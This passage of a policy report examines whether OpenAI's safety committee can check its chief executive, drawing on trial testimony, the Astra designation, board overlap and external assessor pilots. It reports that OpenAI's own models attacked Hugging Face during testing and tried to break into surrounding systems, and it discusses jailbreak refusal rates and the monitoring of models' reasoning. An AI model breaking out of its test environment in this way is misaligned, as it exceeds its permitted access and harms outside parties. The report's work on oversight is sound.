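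The attack raises a harder problem because it happened during testing, when there was no release to halt. The committee oversees model development as well as deployment, and it can require "mitigation measures", which could include stopping a training run. But the strongest measure named in the California Attorney General's memorandum is halting a release. If Altman wanted to continue training a model and the committee wanted him to stop, the published terms would not clearly settle whose decision would stand.

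## Has the committee used its power, and is it a real check?

The committee has twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, according to its chair, Zico Kolter. There is no public sign that Altman has tried to release a model over the committee's objection, so nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee could win a serious disagreement.

### Kolter's testimony

Kolter gave the figure under oath in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a former investor in OpenAI, accused the company of illegally abandoning its nonprofit origins. Not For Private Gain quotes him from the trial transcript of May 12, 2026: "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He added that the committee had asked for information or more data before a final review many other times, which also delayed the model. He said that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

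The quotation does not name the models the committee delayed, and Not For Private Gain could not establish when or why the committee delayed them. Neither of the two formal requests could have been about Astra, because Kolter testified three months before OpenAI first reported that Astra might be Critical.

His mention of a "final review" may be as important as the two delays, because it suggests that the committee normally reviews a major model before release, although version 2 of the Preparedness Framework does not require this. If so, the "effective approval right" in the restructuring agreements is probably closer to a sign-off than to a power the committee uses only if it happens to hear of a problem.

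Kolter has an obvious interest in showing that his committee works, but he was also a sworn witness describing specific events. The absence of pushback is the weaker part of his evidence, because management may accept the committee's authority, or the committee may have asked only for delays that hardly affected the company. It is hard to tell which without knowing the dates and the models involved.

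### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI has publicly outlined the committee's part in its response to the July 2026 attack, which the company's own models carried out during testing. In its July 21 disclosure of the attack, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was "regularly briefing" the committee on new restrictions in its research systems and their effects. Three days later, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and oversight from the committee. OpenAI also promised to go through the completed review with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group.

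OpenAI has not said when it first told the committee about the problem. The timing matters because the company had warnings before the attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27, and on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. The agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7, according to Not For Private Gain, which could not find out whether anyone had told the committee about these earlier failures.

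A few part-time directors cannot reasonably be expected to rule on every security alert, and staff probably had to make the June 27 decision quickly. The July decision to resume testing is better evidence of how well the committee oversees OpenAI. By then the company had several warnings to consider together, and one of its employees later admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while". Either the committee knew about them and misjudged the danger by letting the work continue, or it did not know and so could not use its power to require safeguards.

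OpenAI asked two outside AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate how the models had behaved, but the investigation was not designed to establish what managers told directors. On November 16, California sued OpenAI over the attack, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The lawsuit could reveal more about who knew what, and when.

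### The decision to go ahead with Astra

OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on September 1, 2026, without the framework update it had promised to make first.

OpenAI did slow down. Besides the partial pause it announced on August 7, it held back some larger training runs for future versions of the model and restarted the largest on August 28. Four days later, OpenAI wrote in its post confirming the designation that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release".

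That conclusion required a good deal of judgment, because version 2 had no ready-made Critical standard to compare the test results with. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other protections still have to catch the remaining 8.5 percent. In another test, based on the Hugging Face attack, Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56 percent of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Somebody had to decide that results like these were good enough for the first Critical model.

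Neither post names that person or mentions the committee. Both attribute every decision to "we". By default, that person would have been Altman. The committee may also have reviewed the evidence, given Kolter's account of its usual practice.

Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI was improvising its protections "at the moment of need". OpenAI argues that the framework worked, because it prompted the company to identify the danger, pause work and strengthen its safeguards. This is a fair defence of the pauses, but it does not explain why the company had no standard ready for a threshold it had defined 16 months earlier, or show whether the committee had ever asked for one.

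Later in September, OpenAI decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company's explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will hold back an important product, but anyone from the testers to the board could have made it. OpenAI has since released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

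### Does the chief executive have too much power?

Altman picks his own advisers and can decide without them, so nothing binding would stop him from releasing a risky model unless the committee or the board stepped in.

The usual defence of such an arrangement is that a single decision-maker is clearly responsible if a release goes wrong, whereas a panel can spread the blame until nobody is held responsible. An advisory group that cannot block a release may also be more willing to give blunt advice. Directors who disagree with Altman can reverse his decision or, in the extreme case, replace him.

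OpenAI's history weakens the last part of that defence. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days. Directors would probably hesitate to try it again. A power to delay one model is more useful because the committee can use it without starting a fight over who runs the company.

The 2023 board's stated complaint was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, has since described a similar dispute. She testified in the Musk case that Altman once wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury* that she answered "no" when asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth.

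Murati now runs a rival AI company, and her account is one side of the story. The board she described may also not have been the Safety Advisory Group. But if her account is right, a model never reaching the chief executive's advisers is a greater danger than him openly overruling them. The committee can do little about a skipped review if nobody tells it.

### Does the veto come too late?

By the time Altman has approved a model, OpenAI may have set a launch date and promised the model to customers. Directors who object would then have to stop a launch already under way over a harm that may never occur, so they would probably do this rarely.

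Kolter's testimony partly answers this objection. The committee did ask for delays, and its requests for more data often took effect before the final review, when changing course is easier. Directors can also slow a launch by requesting data, without accusing anyone of recklessness.

A veto can change behaviour even if the committee almost never uses it, because staff who expect hard questions from Kolter have a reason to fix problems first. A small number of formal delays could therefore mean that the committee is effective, but a timid committee would produce the same small number. Kolter testified 20 months after the committee gained its authority over launches in September 2024, and the two formal requests for delay in that time are consistent with either explanation. He described delays but no refusals, so his testimony does not show what the committee would do about a model that more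 time could not make safe.

### Can the committee find out what it needs to know?

The committee's most serious weakness is probably that it depends on management for information. Its members serve part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, for grantmaking and general operations, and still had no chief executive in September.

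The restructuring agreements require the company to give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs, at no cost. OpenAI has not published the contract for this support, so the committee may have more help than outsiders can see. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave little reason to think so at the trial. He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety researchers, and a committee can oversee a company without doing its own research, but it would still need someone to read the evaluations closely and notice what is missing.

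The dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team makes this more pressing. OpenAI denies doing so, and the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Constantin (2026) argued in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* that no single team now "holds the whole picture". Saachi Jain, the head of safety, could assemble that picture for the committee, but she works for the company the committee is supposed to check.

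Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 gave the committee a member who can challenge technical evidence himself. He is also unlikely to be complacent. In his statement on joining, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

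One expert director cannot replace a staff, though, and he can examine only the information he receives. Employees are another possible source of information, but OpenAI dismissed three of them, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. In their October letter, which they also addressed to a body called the Mission Advisory Council, they wrote that their firing had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

The reasons for the dismissals are disputed. Korbak and colleagues denied leaking information to the press about a new design that would make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and according to the letter, his dealings with outsiders were consistent with policies that OpenAI was still developing. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable, and believed that senior people at OpenAI supported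 this work. Wang, who had access to an executive's email for recruiting, accidentally opened a sensitive message and, according to the letter, reported it within minutes.

OpenAI may have had good grounds to restrict contacts with outsiders or access to confidential material, but the committee would still have a problem if employees concluded that raising safety concerns was dangerous. The letter asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, preserve its ability to monitor models' reasoning, and keep a promise to bring in independent assessors.

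OpenAI partly kept that promise with the pilot it announced in November. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms most useful to the committee. Transluce will give the committee its complete, unredacted findings, so the committee will have evidence that does not pass through Altman's staff. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can take the dispute to executives and the committee, and if that fails, to the committee directly.

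The public will see less than the committee does. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from its report, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI also approves the assessors' staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them.

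Altman had pledged on September 12 to give outside evaluators access like that of employees. Transluce wrote that the access it received was "not comparable" to that. Researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) made a similar complaint. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that OpenAI had not met Altman's pledge. He welcomed the choice of assessors, however, and thought OpenAI had plausibly met a separate set of commitments, the White House Accord.

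The first assessments focus on how models behave during training and internal use, and on the safeguards during both. They should help the committee more with incidents like the Hugging Face attack than with deciding whether a model has crossed a High or Critical threshold, for which it will still rely mostly on OpenAI's own tests.

### Do the two boards share too many directors?

In early September 2026, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so nine of the ten were overseeing a business they helped run.

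The overlap has some advantages. Directors who attend both boards know the company's plans and can act on a concern without first persuading a separate group. In both roles, they must put the mission ahead of shareholders' returns on safety and security issues. The restructuring agreements require them to take annual training on their duties to each board, which the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide. This training may help directors recognise a conflict without removing it.

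Some directors also have business reasons to want new models. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Only one of the six, Adam D'Angelo, is on the committee. His company, Quora, runs the chatbot platform Poe, which is a major OpenAI customer and could benefit from a stronger model. But he was also on the board that dismissed Altman in 2023, so he may not always side with management.

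Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, and the agreements gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second such director. The two bank chief executives who joined in July do not qualify, because they serve on both boards. Christiano is the obvious candidate, since he wrote that he was joining "the OpenAI nonprofit board" and did not mention the company's. But he did not say that he was filling the required seat.

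If Christiano stays off the company's board, he and Kolter will be the only ones of the committee's five known members who don't serve on both boards. D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman will still serve on both. If the committee decides by majority vote, Kolter and Christiano would need at least one of those three to vote with them to halt a release.
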